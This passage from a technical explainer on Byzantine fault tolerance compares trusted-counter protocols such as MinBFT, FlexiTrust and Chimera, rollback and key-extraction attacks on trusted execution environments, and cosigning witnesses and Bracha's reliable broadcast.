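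| Restriction on faulty machines | Broadcast | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |
| Weak non-equivocation | 2*f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Unforgeable signatures | *f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |
| Strong non-equivocation | *f* + 1 | 2*f* + 1 |

The second row means that three generals can cope with one traitor without signatures if messengers are punctual and the commander can't send two different orders. A lieutenant who receives an order from the commander follows it and ignores the other lieutenant's report. If no order arrives by the deadline, he knows the commander is the traitor. The other lieutenant must then be loyal, so he can follow that lieutenant's report. On an asynchronous network this reasoning fails, because a lieutenant who has received no order can't tell whether the commander is a traitor or the order is just late. C faces this situation in the four-run proof.

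With *f* traitors, the generals need *f* + 1 rounds of messages, counting the commander's order as the first. The number of messages grows as *n* to the power *f* + 1 in the algorithm Madsen and Debois give. Strong non-equivocation needs only one round, because everyone has the same message as soon as it arrives. Consensus still requires a majority of correct machines, because faulty ones can lie about their own proposals. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) gives the same requirement, *n* > 2*f*, for a group with a global broadcast channel.

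Strong non-equivocation seems unlikely to get around the 1985 impossibility result for asynchronous consensus, although Madsen and Debois suggested it might. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that result in a model that already lets a machine send one message to all the others in a single step.

Even the strong form lets a sender tell nobody. In the thesis that includes the 2020 paper, Madsen considers two companies, A and B, that share a process in which either may take the first step, but not both. A takes it without notifying B. B then takes it too, which puts the process in a state that its rules forbid. Trusted hardware that forces each company's software to follow its own part of the process doesn't prevent this, because B's software has no sign that its step is no longer allowed. Two parties can't solve the problem by themselves if messages between them may get lost. Madsen's remedy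 is to add machines and have the group agree on each step before anyone takes it, which means that neither company can act on its own.

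## Do protocols built on trusted counters pay off in practice?

In theory, trusted counters and signatures let a replicated service run on *f* fewer machines. Veronese, Correia and colleagues argued in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that each replica costs far more than its hardware. Each one needs a different operating system and application software so that replicas don't fail together, and somebody has to develop and maintain them all. But messages then have to pass through a trusted component, which takes time and can itself fail.

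In 2013 they published MinBFT, the protocol that later designs usually measure themselves against.

### Two rounds of messages

MinBFT's trusted component, a unique sequential identifier generator (USIG), works like TrInc, except that the host can't choose the counter value. For each message, the USIG increases the counter by one and returns the new value with a certificate.

In a group of three with A as leader, a request goes through these steps:

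1. The client signs the request and sends it to all three replicas.
2. A gets a number for the request from its USIG and sends both to B and C in a PREPARE message.
3. Each replica that accepts the proposal gets a number from its own USIG and sends everyone a COMMIT message containing both certificates.
4. A replica with *f* + 1 valid COMMIT messages, which is two here, executes the request and replies.
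5. The client accepts the result after *f* + 1 matching replies.

The replicas exchange two rounds of messages, whereas PBFT and A2M-PBFT-EA need three. PBFT uses the extra round to make sure that the leader sent everyone the same proposal.

### Why a receiver can't skip a number

As with A2M and TrInc, unique numbers alone aren't enough. A could send payment 1 to B as number 7 and payment 2 to C as number 8, both with genuine certificates. If C accepted number 8 without receiving number 7, B and C would execute different payments.

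MinBFT therefore requires each replica to process a sender's messages in numerical order, without gaps. C has to wait for number 7. Once it arrives, C executes payment 1 first, as B did. A can't easily withhold number 7, because C can also get it from B, whose COMMIT message contains A's proposal and certificate. If nobody supplies it, C processes nothing more from A and asks for a new leader.

Consecutive numbers also make it easier to replace a leader. In A2M-PBFT-EA, a replica has to prove with special lookups that it isn't hiding a vote. In MinBFT, each replica reports every message it has sent since the last checkpoint, and the report gets the next number. If a replica's checkpoint message was number 40 and its report is number 58, the report must list messages 41 to 57. If the replica left out a vote, the list would have a gap, and correct replicas would ignore the report.

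### MinBFT against PBFT

Veronese and colleagues compared the two protocols on 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines with a gigabit network. Each group could tolerate one fault, so PBFT ran on four machines and MinBFT on three. The requests did nothing, and no machine failed. These are the times for a single request:

| System | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Original PBFT | 0.4 |
| PBFT rewritten in Java | 1.8 |
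| MinBFT in Java, USIG in a virtual machine | 2.3 |
| MinBFT in Java, USIG in a TPM | 1,617 |

MinBFT took almost six times as long as the original PBFT, but most of the difference came from the Java implementation. Under heavy load, MinBFT's peak throughput was 10% higher than PBFT's. Batching may explain some of this gain, since MinBFT grouped up to 200 requests into one decision and PBFT up to 70.

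When artificial network delays exceeded 2 milliseconds, MinBFT also responded faster than PBFT. Part of this advantage exists only when *f* = 1, because a replica then needs just two COMMIT messages, its own and the leader's, and the leader's arrives at almost the same time as the proposal.

The fast version had weak protection because an administrator who controls the machine could tamper with the virtual machine, and the prototype didn't save its counter to permanent storage. The TPM resists a malicious administrator, but it took 797 milliseconds to issue each number. By batching more than 20,000 requests at a time, the TPM version still reached about 23,400 operations per second, but it alternated between accepting nothing for 3.5 seconds and working for one second.

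### A client left waiting

For a decade, similar protocols also used trusted counters to reduce the number of machines. In *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argued that this was the wrong goal, because protocols with 2*f* + 1 replicas can leave clients without an answer, lose safety after a rollback and process requests too slowly. They proposed FlexiTrust, a family of protocols that keeps the trusted counter but returns to 3*f* + 1 replicas. Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) replied in *Vivisecting the Dissection*. All six had helped design protocols with 2*f* + 1 replicas, and three had worked on MinBFT.

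Gupta and colleagues' first example has three replicas, A, B and C. The leader, A, is faulty and sends a request only to B. Two votes are enough, so B executes the request and replies to the client. The client needs two matching replies but gets only one, because A stays silent and the network delays B's messages to C. C asks for a new leader, but that takes two replicas, and neither A nor B joins in. According to Gupta and colleagues, C must then discard B's messages when they arrive, because it has already voted to replace A. The client may have to wait until the next checkpoint. With four replicas and quorums of three, at least two correct replicas would have accepted the request, enough to satisfy the client.

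The step in which C discards the messages doesn't match MinBFT as Veronese and colleagues describe it. In their protocol, a replica keeps accepting messages under the old leader until *f* + 1 replicas have asked for a new one, so C could still process B's late messages and send the missing reply.

Bessani and colleagues nevertheless acknowledged that clients can be left waiting. They traced the problem to the lack of a guarantee that when one correct replica accepts a request, every other correct replica eventually will too. PBFT also lacks this guarantee, and it can leave clients waiting if they need more than *f* + 1 replies, as they do with one of its shortcuts for reading data.

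Their remedy is for a replica that accepts a request to send the others proof of the decision. Gupta and colleagues had considered this and warned that the extra messages could reduce throughput considerably. Bessani and colleagues calculated the cost for MinBFT with batches of 500 requests:

| Extra load | *f* = 10 | *f* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2% | 5% |
| Bandwidth, 256-byte requests | 10% | 89% |
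| Bandwidth, 1-kilobyte requests | 3% | 23% |

The remedy therefore adds little overhead for small groups but can add a lot for large groups with short requests. Combining the signatures in each proof into one would reduce the bandwidth. Replicas could also wait briefly before sending a proof and skip it if the others have evidently decided, which would remove the overhead in normal operation. Bessani and colleagues didn't test any of this on a running system.

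### Counters that go back

If a faulty leader can return its trusted component to an earlier state, it can get a second certificate for a number it has already used. Gupta and colleagues showed that a single machine could then make correct MinBFT replicas execute different requests in the same position. Many designs keep their counters in SGX, which doesn't by itself prevent such resets. Hardware that does takes tens of milliseconds per access.

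Bessani and colleagues answered by pointing to Hybster, a 2017 protocol that also uses SGX. An administrator installs a secret key in each trusted component when the system starts, and neither the key nor the counter leaves protected memory. A restarted component has no key, so it can't sign anything, and the group treats its machine as failed. A rollback therefore leaves the group with one fewer working machine but doesn't break safety.

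A power cut affecting more than *f* machines therefore stops the service, even if the machines restart normally. For planned restarts, an administrator can save the trusted component's state and reinstall it afterward. Bessani and colleagues acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet worked out recovery and reconfiguration for systems with trusted components.

### Requests in single file

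Since a counter only goes up, each machine has to attest to requests in order, as in A2M-PBFT-EA. Gupta and colleagues concluded that such protocols can't work on several requests in parallel. They calculated the maximum throughput as the batch size divided by (the number of phases × the round-trip time). With batches of 100 requests, two phases and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, that would be 500 requests per second.

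Bessani and colleagues replied that a leader can send proposal 8 immediately after proposal 7, without waiting for votes on either. Certificates must be created in order, but receivers can verify them in any order. MinBFT as published takes only partial advantage of this, because its leader can send many proposals ahead but a replica sends its COMMIT message for a request only after accepting the previous one.

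Hybster divides requests among several partitions and merges the results in a fixed order. Each partition has its own trusted counter, so counters on different processor cores can work at the same time. Gupta and colleagues objected that each partition is still sequential. A trusted component could instead track a range of slots and let the host fill them in any order. This would need more memory, and Bessani and colleagues knew of no detailed study of the idea.

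### One leader with two counters

In Flexi-BFT, Gupta and colleagues' version of MinBFT, only the leader uses a trusted counter. With 3*f* + 1 replicas and quorums of 2*f* + 1, any two quorums share a correct replica, so the other replicas don't need counters and can vote on proposals in any order. The leader's trusted component can create new counters with a chosen starting value, so a new leader can continue the old leader's numbering.

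Bessani and colleagues noticed that the published description doesn't explain how replicas know which counter the leader must use. A faulty leader, A, could create one counter, bind payment 1 to number 7 and send the attestation to B. It could then create another counter, bind payment 2 to number 7 and send that attestation to C. Each counter works as specified and issues number 7 only once. If B and C accept whichever counter A presents as the latest, A has equivocated with two genuine attestations. A certificate that the counter is new doesn't prevent this, because both counters are new.

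While A is still leader, the overlap between quorums limits the damage, because payments 1 and 2 can't both get three votes in a group of four. Suppose A, B and D vote for payment 1, and B collects all three votes and executes it. A and B reply, so the client accepts the result. If B then becomes unreachable, the next leader has to rely on A, C and D. A and C present payment 2, while D presents payment 1 but hasn't received the other votes for it. Both payments have valid attestations for number 7, so the next leader can't tell from the attestations which one B executed.

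Bessani and colleagues didn't claim to have proved an error, since a fuller specification might rule this out. One way to do so is to determine each certificate's identity by a rule everyone knows. Hybster includes the view number in that identity, so a receiver can check a message without relying on the leader to identify the current counter. Bessani and colleagues call this preventing equivocation. MinBFT only detects it, because a receiver has to follow a sender's complete sequence to find a conflict.

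### Fewer machines or more throughput?

Gupta and colleagues tested the protocols in a cloud data centre on ResilientDB, a platform that several of them had helped develop. In the main test, every protocol ran with enough replicas to tolerate eight faults, which meant 25 for PBFT and FlexiTrust and 17 for the others. PBFT processed more requests per second than any of the protocols with 2*f* + 1 replicas. Flexi-BFT's throughput was up to 22% higher than PBFT's and up to 87% higher than MinBFT's.

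They also compared two faster variants, MinZZ and Flexi-ZZ, in which replicas execute requests in the leader's order without voting first. To finish in one phase, MinZZ needs matching replies from all 2*f* + 1 of its replicas, while Flexi-ZZ needs them from only 2*f* + 1 of its 3*f* + 1. Flexi-ZZ, unlike MinZZ, can therefore stay at full speed when a replica other than the leader fails. Although Flexi-ZZ uses more machines, its throughput per machine was still 21% to 42% higher than MinZZ's, depending on the size of the group.

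Bessani and colleagues considered these results an artefact of the implementation. By their count, the leader in Flexi-BFT needs 50% more bandwidth than in MinBFT, and each replica verifies twice as many signatures. They inferred that the tests had never saturated the network, but they ran no tests of their own.

Some of Gupta and colleagues' results support that view. In their version of A2M-PBFT-EA, the processors were partly idle because they were waiting for messages. With parallel processing turned off, Flexi-BFT handled 33% fewer requests than MinZZ. The tests show the value of parallel processing, but they don't show how a fully parallel protocol with 2*f* + 1 replicas would compare.

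The speed of the counter matters even more. The main tests kept counters in SGX's ordinary protected memory, where all the protocols were open to rollback. Gupta and colleagues then simulated slower counters in groups of 97 replicas and measured the maximum number of requests per second:

| Time per counter access | Flexi-ZZ | MinZZ | MinBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 87,000 | 49,000 | 39,000 |
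| 2.5 ms | 40,000 | 40,000 | 34,000 |
| 10 ms | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 ms | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

PBFT, which uses no counter, handled 40,000 in the same setting. Most of the permanent counters that Gupta and colleagues surveyed took 30 milliseconds or more, and with a 30-millisecond counter, PBFT was about 13 times faster than any of the three. Larger batches would narrow the gap, but clients would have to wait longer, as they did in the TPM version of MinBFT.

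### Memory instead of a counter

*uBFT* also needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas, but it uses single-writer registers instead of a counter. These registers are stronger in theory, and they sit in memory that machines access over a fast network.

The protocol rarely has to use this memory. When all the replicas respond promptly, they confirm to one another without signatures that they received the same message. If a replica is slow or faulty, the sender signs the message, and each receiver writes a digest of it to one of its own registers, where the others can check for a conflict.

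With three replicas, the memory-based design took 2.2 microseconds to protect a small message from equivocation when every replica responded, and about 86 microseconds otherwise. An SGX counter takes about 16 microseconds in either case, so the memory-based design is faster only when every replica responds. Signatures account for most of the time in the slower case. Access to the shared memory took 14 microseconds of the total time for a request.

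A complete request took as little as 10 microseconds in *uBFT*, compared with at least 566 in MinBFT. The comparison favours *uBFT* because its code, unlike MinBFT's, was written for the fast network. MinBFT's clients also had to create digital signatures, which is slow, and the test used simulated SGX delays. Without the client signatures, MinBFT was up to 24% faster than *uBFT*'s slow path.

The design still relies on trusted memory servers, which may crash but must never misbehave in any other way. Tolerating one memory server crash requires three of these servers, in addition to the three replicas. Each memory server needs less than a megabyte, and many applications can share the same servers. To keep memory use low, *uBFT* guarantees delivery of only each sender's most recent messages (the last 128 in most of the tests).

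### A counter in the network card

TNIC, the network card that Giantsidi and colleagues designed, numbers each message as it leaves the machine. The receiving card accepts a message only if it has the next expected number, so the hardware enforces the same rule as MinBFT.

The card keeps a separate counter for each connection, so a leader could send B and C different messages with the same number. To broadcast without equivocation, the leader has to attest to each message once and send everyone the same attested copy.

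Giantsidi and colleagues built a small replicated service with three servers, one of which could be faulty. It had four to six times the throughput of versions that used SGX or an isolated virtual machine on an AMD processor, but was 2.4 times slower than a version with no hardware protection. Batching messages in groups of 16 made it about 15 times faster. These figures are estimates based on simulated delays for the card.

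Running a complete crash-tolerant protocol, Raft, inside the AMD virtual machine was about 2.5 times faster than the TNIC service, but it required trusting 2.3 million lines of code, including an operating system, instead of 2,114. If an attacker gets into that code, Raft offers no protection, since it tolerates only crashes.

### Little sign of production use

Gupta and colleagues mention one framework, Microsoft's CCF, which uses SGX to log and attest requests. But CCF lets its users choose the consensus protocol, so it isn't evidence that anyone runs MinBFT or a similar design. *uBFT* reports that data centres have not adopted Byzantine fault tolerance of any kind, and Giantsidi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was rarely adopted because of its complexity and limited performance. Blockchains are the main exception, but those that use Tendermint rely on the larger quorum overlap instead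 of trusted counters.

The performance figures for MinBFT, FlexiTrust, uBFT and TNIC all come from research prototypes, and the newest are from 2025. None of the tests measured how long it took to replace a failed leader.

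## What happens when the trusted part is rolled back, copied or broken?

Protocols built on A2M, TrInc or MinBFT's USIG assume that the trusted component follows its specification. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on who might want to break the component. Chun and colleagues distinguish two threat models. In the faulty application model, the operator is honest, but an outsider has taken over the machine's software, for instance with a virus. In the faulty operator model, the operator wants to cheat and controls everything on the machine except the trusted component.

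A bank that runs all its own replicas mainly has to worry about outsiders, so it can set up the trusted components itself and lock the server room. If a storage company's customers don't trust it, someone else, such as a hardware manufacturer, has to provide the trusted components and vouch for them.

### Five places to put the log

Chun and colleagues considered five places where A2M could run. All five protect it from compromised application software, but only two protect it from the operator:

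| Where A2M runs | What keeps the application out | Withstands a cheating operator? |
|---|---|---|
| On a third party's server | The network | Yes |
| In an isolated program on the same machine | The operating system or programming language | No |
| In a separate virtual machine | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines | No |
| Inside the hypervisor | The hypervisor itself | No |
| In tamper-resistant hardware | The device | Yes |

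In the three middle rows, the barrier is software that the operator installs. A cheating operator could install a modified hypervisor, read A2M's signing key from memory and sign two entries for the same slot. A third party's server keeps the key out of the operator's reach, but everyone then needs online access to that third party. Tamper-resistant hardware removes that need, although Chun and colleagues expected it to be slow to reach the market.

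Many later protocols use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of an ordinary processor where code runs beyond the operating system's reach. The protected program is often called an enclave. Intel's SGX is one example of a TEE, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are newer ones that protect entire virtual machines. The manufacturer vouches for the processor's keys, so a TEE counts as hardware in the table. But an enclave loses its memory whenever it restarts and relies on the host to store anything it will need afterward.

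### Signing slot 9 twice

Suppose A's enclave fills slot 8 and saves its state to A's disk. It then signs "payment 1" for slot 9, and A sends the attestation to B. A restarts the enclave and gives it the state saved after slot 8. The enclave finds slot 9 empty and signs "payment 2" for it, and A sends this attestation to C. Both attestations are genuine, and the enclave has followed its program throughout.

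Enclaves normally seal the state they save, which means they encrypt and authenticate it with a key that the host can't obtain. Sealing stops A from reading or changing the saved state, but not from returning an old copy. The copy from slot 8 is still authentic, and nothing in it shows that a newer copy exists. The enclave can't detect the old copy by keeping a digest of the newest one in its own memory, because the restart erases that memory.

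A can also equivocate by copying the enclave. It starts two instances from the same saved state and connects B to one and C to the other. Both instances can unseal the state because they run the same program on the same processor. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) calls this a forking attack. TrInc rules out this attack by assuming that no two devices share an identity, but a host can start the same enclave any number of times.

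### A counter that survives the restart

An enclave can use a permanent hardware counter to detect an old copy of its state. It raises the counter each time it saves its state and includes the new value in the sealed copy. After a restart, it compares the value in the copy with the counter. If the copy from slot 8 contains the value 8 and the counter is at 9, the enclave rejects the copy.

The enclave can't raise the counter and save its state in a single step, so a crash can happen between the two. If it raises the counter first, a crash leaves an honest host with no saved state that matches the counter. If it saves first, a dishonest host can crash it before the counter goes up and then restore the older state. The counter is also tied to one machine, so the service is hard to move to another.

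The other problem is speed. When Brandenburger and colleagues made a small database wait 60 milliseconds for a simulated SGX counter at every request, it handled about 12 operations per second, however many clients it had.

*Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes FastBFT, a protocol that uses the hardware counter much less often. Replicas vote by revealing their shares of a one-time secret, and the leader combines the shares into one short message. Each enclave numbers messages with a fast counter in its own memory and raises the hardware counter only when it saves its state, for example before a planned restart.

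Suppose the fast counter has reached 500 and the hardware counter goes from 6 to 7. The enclave seals the pair (7, 500). After the restart, it accepts the pair only if the hardware counter still reads 7, so it rejects an older pair such as (6, 300). The service therefore waits for the slow hardware counter at each restart instead of at each message.

If the host stops an enclave without warning, the enclave is supposed to find a mismatch when it restarts and refuse to continue, but the published steps don't seem to guarantee this. Suppose the enclave loads (7, 500), counts up to 550 and then loses power. The hardware counter still reads 7, so the old pair matches and the enclave would reuse the numbers from 501 to 550. Raising the hardware counter once more after every load would prevent this.

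FastBFT treats an unplanned restart as a crash and lets the machine rejoin with help from the other replicas. The enclave resets its counter only after receiving the same signed value from *f* + 1 replicas, at least one of which must be correct. A faulty leader could abuse this by obtaining an attestation, restarting and asking the others for the earlier value. The replicas therefore refuse to help a restarted leader until another leader has taken over.

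### What peers can and cannot restore

A restarted replica can recover most of its data from its peers, because they hold copies of the same log, but they don't hold a reliable record of how it voted. If it loses the record of its vote in a leader election, it might vote for a different candidate in the same election.

The 2025 protocol Achilles solves this without a hardware counter. According to Liu and colleagues in *Chimera*, a restarted machine skips ahead several views (periods under one leader) to one in which it can't have voted yet. It may then have to wait until the group reaches that view. In return, Achilles is faster in normal operation. In a test by Wen and colleagues on a local network, it tolerated 32 faults and handled 79,000 transactions per second with a delay of about 5 milliseconds, the best result of the protocols they compared.

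A group can instead treat the restarted machine as a new member, but the machine must then copy all the data again, which can take hours or days for a large blockchain. The group can also accept that rollbacks will happen and return to 3*f* + 1 machines, as FlexiTrust does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this reduced throughput by about 10% for small groups and 20% when the group had to tolerate 20 faults.

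Chimera combines a hardware counter with recovery from other replicas. The counter protects only a replica's current view and its vote in that view, which change when the leader changes. The replica recovers its much larger log from the other replicas. Ordinary requests therefore don't have to wait for the counter.

Chimera also handles crashes between raising the counter and saving the state. The counter always equals the view number, and the enclave raises both by one at a time. Suppose an enclave restarts with the counter at 12 and a sealed record from view 11. It can't tell whether the machine crashed before saving view 12 or the host is hiding the newer record. Either way, it enters view 12 without voting there, so it can't contradict any earlier vote missing from its record. This avoids the long skip in Achilles, but a replica that has fallen ten views behind must raise the counter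 ten times, which would take about a second with a TPM.

A second counter records whether the replica was the leader when it stopped. A restarted leader can then move to the next view, collect replies from *f* + 1 replicas and resume from the most recent log among them, without waiting for an election. Liu and colleagues checked a formal model of the design and built it into two existing replication systems. They report higher throughput and faster recovery than the earlier methods they tested.

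### Letting the clients remember

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), designed by Brandenburger and colleagues, uses the clients' memory instead of a counter or other servers. An enclave numbers all operations and links them in a hash chain. Each client keeps the number and digest of its own last operation and sends them with its next request. The enclave compares them with its records and stops if they don't match.

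Suppose B's last operation was number 9 and C's was number 5, and the host restores the enclave to its state after number 8. If B sends another request, its number and digest don't match the enclave's records, so the enclave stops. If C sends a request instead, they match, so the enclave accepts the request and assigns it number 9 again. From then on, the host has to keep B and C apart, just as a dishonest SUNDR server would. LCM therefore detects some rollbacks but can't prevent them.

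With each reply, the enclave reports the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have seen. If the host splits off a minority of clients, that number stops rising for them, which is a warning sign. A client can wait until the number reaches an important operation before relying on it.

With several requests per batch, LCM achieved 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same SGX database without rollback protection. It was at least 96 times faster than the version with the simulated hardware counter. It added about 45 bytes to each request and each reply. However, LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another, so it suits a company's own staff better than the public.

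### The attacks of 2025

All these remedies assume that the enclave's keys remain secret. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that extract secrets from TEEs through a device attached to the server's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. A third, WireTap, broke the server version of SGX through the same kind of access, according to the title of its paper, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites.

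The most serious consequence for non-equivocation is that attackers can extract attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail attack can extract the complete provisioning certification key on Intel TDX, which verifiers rely on to check that an attestation comes from a genuine Intel processor. The same paper presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation key.

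Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the fact that current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. Consumer versions of SGX resisted this kind of attack because they varied the encryption with every write, but Intel has phased out SGX on consumer processors. AMD has introduced defences against some attacks on memory, but according to *TEE Anchor*, removing the shared weakness requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

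*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, since someone has to install the device. That helps a customer who trusts the data centre and fears outsiders, but not in the faulty operator model, because the operator has physical access to the server.

In 2007, Chun and colleagues expected that only extremely expensive physical attacks could defeat tamper-resistant hardware, whereas the Battering RAM paper presents its attack as low-cost. But Chun and colleagues had in mind a sealed coprocessor with physical protection for all its parts. A server TEE keeps its data in ordinary memory modules that anyone with access to the machine can reach, so the 2025 attacks don't show that sealed coprocessors are equally weak.

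### Why one key is enough

B accepts an attestation because it has a valid signature from a certified key, but B can't observe the counter behind it. If A extracts the key, A can write "payment 1, counter from 8 to 9" for B and "payment 2, counter from 8 to 9" for C, and sign both in ordinary software. Both statements pass every check, although the real counter may never have moved.

This is worse than a rollback, which requires A to restart the enclave each time and get past whatever protects its saved state. With the key, A can equivocate as often as it likes, even after reconnecting the server to an intact counter. A hardware counter, Chimera's recovery rules and the checks in LCM don't help, because the forged statements never pass through the enclave.

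A single stolen key can also make it unsafe to run with fewer replicas, because A may be the only replica that two quorums share, and it can now cast conflicting votes. If all the trusted components share one secret key, extracting it from a single machine compromises the whole group.

B and C can still expose A by comparing their attestations, but only after the fact, as with an ordinary signed hash chain. Until someone revokes the key, readers who don't compare their copies have no protection.

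### Groups in which only some machines have trusted hardware

In *Breaking Fault Lines*, Wen and colleagues asked how many faults a group can tolerate if only *m* of its *n* replicas have TEEs. Any *f* replicas may be faulty, with or without a TEE. On a network where messages may be delayed for an unknown time but eventually arrive promptly, the limit is:

*f* < max(*n*/3, *m*/2)

So the group needs either 3*f* + 1 replicas of any kind or 2*f* + 1 replicas with TEEs. Adding TEEs to only a few replicas doesn't increase the number of faults the group can tolerate. A group of ten can tolerate three faults if eight or fewer of its replicas have TEEs, and four if at least nine do.

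The Raftel protocol accepts two kinds of quorum. A mixed quorum consists of any *n* − *f* replicas. A TEE quorum needs a majority of the replicas with TEEs, and at least *f* + 1 of them. With ten replicas, nine TEEs and four faults, a mixed quorum has six members and a TEE quorum has five.

Any two quorums must share a replica that can't vote both ways. Two mixed quorums of six share at least two replicas, and at least one of those has a TEE because only one replica in the system lacks it. A mixed quorum leaves out only four of the ten replicas, so it must include at least one of the five in any TEE quorum. Two TEE quorums of five also overlap, because only nine replicas have TEEs.

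Even when too few replicas have TEEs to raise the limit, the TEEs can make the protocol faster. A leader with a TEE can't send conflicting proposals, so Raftel skips the rounds that guard against them. In a simulated long-distance network with 97 replicas, 33 of them with TEEs, Raftel took 61% less time to commit a transaction than HotStuff, a protocol without trusted hardware.

Despite the paper's title, its fault model covers missing TEEs but not broken ones. Wen and colleagues assume that nobody can extract a TEE's keys, and they exclude side-channel attacks and rollback. In the group of ten, which is built to tolerate four faults, two TEE quorums of five may have only one replica in common. If an attacker extracts the key from that replica's TEE, the two quorums could approve conflicting transactions, which would break safety.

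### When a whole platform breaks at once

In *Pirateship*, Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for systems whose TEEs may fail. They argue that these failures rarely happen one at a time, because a flaw in one type of processor affects every machine that uses it. They therefore group machines that an attacker might compromise together into platforms. A platform might be all the machines of one cloud provider, or those in one region with the same type of TEE.

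The designers choose separately how many compromised machines the group must tolerate for safety (*f*ₛ) and for liveness (*f*ₗ), and how many crashes (*c*) it must survive while staying live. The minimum number of machines is:

*N* ≥ 2(*c* + *f*ₗ) + *f*ₛ + 1

The formula comes from counting overlapping quorums, as 3*f* + 1 does, but it sets separate limits for machines that may not answer (*c* + *f*ₗ) and machines that may send false messages (*f*ₛ). It reduces to 2*c* + 1 if no TEE can fail, and to 3*f* + 1 if the group must stay safe and live with *f* Byzantine machines.

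Safety alone requires far fewer machines than safety and liveness together. Suppose the largest platform has three machines. Four machines in total are enough to stay safe if that platform is compromised, provided the service may stop. The group needs twelve to also keep running and survive one additional crash.

Pirateship gives clients two levels of confirmation. A transaction is committed once a majority of machines have accepted it, which is safe as long as the TEEs aren't compromised. It is audited once larger quorums have signed it, after which even a compromised platform can't reverse it. The audit needs no extra messages, because each vote covers a hash chain and so also counts for all earlier transactions. A bank could confirm small payments when they are committed and make large ones wait for the audit. In one test of such a service, audited transfers took 1.7 times as long.

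Mishra and colleagues also tested a compromised leader that sent conflicting batches to two parts of the group. Both parts kept committing transactions for about two seconds, but the audits soon stopped because neither part could form the larger quorum that audits require. After a timeout, a new leader took over, and the machines on the losing branch undid their unaudited transactions. Service returned to normal about ten seconds after the attack began.

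With seven machines and two possible compromises, Pirateship committed 345,000 transactions per second. A version of the crash-tolerant protocol Raft with signatures committed 520,000 on five machines but offers no protection if a TEE fails. Most of the difference comes from the two extra machines, since Pirateship reached 87% of Raft's throughput when both used seven.

The guarantee depends on dividing the machines into platforms correctly, and recent attacks make that difficult. In one test, Mishra and colleagues treated the same type of TEE in different regions as separate platforms, reasoning that many attacks require physical access. The software attack on EPYC Milan weakens that argument for machines with those processors. Mixing Intel and AMD machines doesn't fully solve the problem, because TEE.fail affects both. An operator who runs all the machines can attack every platform, so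 a group that has to withstand a cheating operator needs machines controlled by different organisations.

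## Can outside observers enforce one story without trusted hardware?

Independent organisations can prevent equivocation even if the sender's machine has no trusted component. In cosigning, the sender submits each statement to these organisations, called witnesses, and readers accept it only if enough of them have signed it. Cosigning witnesses sign before any reader relies on the statement, whereas PeerReview's witnesses compare a node's digests after it has acted.

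### Seven signatures out of ten

An honest witness signs at most one statement per slot, while a faulty one may sign several or none. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, at most *f* of them faulty, and readers require *q* signatures.

As with replicas, any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* members. To keep readers from accepting conflicting statements, at least one of those must be honest:

2*q* − *n* > *f*

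The honest witnesses must also be able to reach the threshold on their own:

*q* ≤ *n* − *f*

Setting *q* to *n* − *f* in the first condition gives the same bound as for replicas, *n* > 3*f*. For ten witnesses, three of them faulty, only one value of *q* meets both conditions:

| Signatures required | Smallest overlap | Can readers accept two statements? | Can the faulty witnesses block everything? |
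|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 4 | No | No |
| 8 | 6 | No | Yes |

If readers required only six signatures, A could show payment 1 to three honest witnesses and payment 2 to three others. The three faulty witnesses would sign both, giving each payment six signatures. With a threshold of seven, A would need four honest signatures for each payment, or eight in total, but only seven witnesses are honest.

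If every witness has a trusted counter tied to the slot number, the minimum number of witnesses falls to 2*f* + 1, as it does for replicas. Seven witnesses with a threshold of four can then tolerate three faults. But the scheme again depends on trusted hardware, now in the witnesses' machines.

*FastPay* (Baudet, Danezis and Sonnino, 2020) describes a payment system built on cosigning, with 3*f* + 1 authorities as the witnesses. Each slot is an account and a sequence number. The payer sends a signed order to all the authorities, and each one signs it if the balance is sufficient and no other order from that account is pending. Once the payer has 2*f* + 1 signatures, the recipient can be sure the payment will go through. The authorities never communicate with one another, because the payer relays all the messages. Confirmation took less than 100 milliseconds within one continent, and 20 authorities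 handled over 80,000 transactions per second in the laboratory.

A payer who equivocates can lock their own account. With four authorities, two might sign payment 1 and the other two payment 2. Neither payment gets the required three signatures, and the authorities won't sign anything else from that account while a payment is pending. According to *Scaling Distributed Ledgers and Privacy-Preserving Applications* (2021), the only other outcome is that one of the two payments succeeds.

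### From cosigning to reliable broadcast

Cosigning alone lets a sender give a fully signed statement to B and nothing to C. Reliable broadcast rules this out by requiring that if one correct machine accepts a message, all of them eventually do. A protocol that Gabriel Bracha published in 1987 achieves this without signatures, by having the recipients act as one another's witnesses. *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives its thresholds:

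1. The sender sends its message to everyone.
2. Each machine sends everyone an "echo" of the message it received.
3. A machine sends everyone a "ready" message once it has matching echoes from more than (*n* + *f*)/2 machines, or matching ready messages from *f* + 1.
4. A machine accepts the message once it has 2*f* + 1 matching ready messages.

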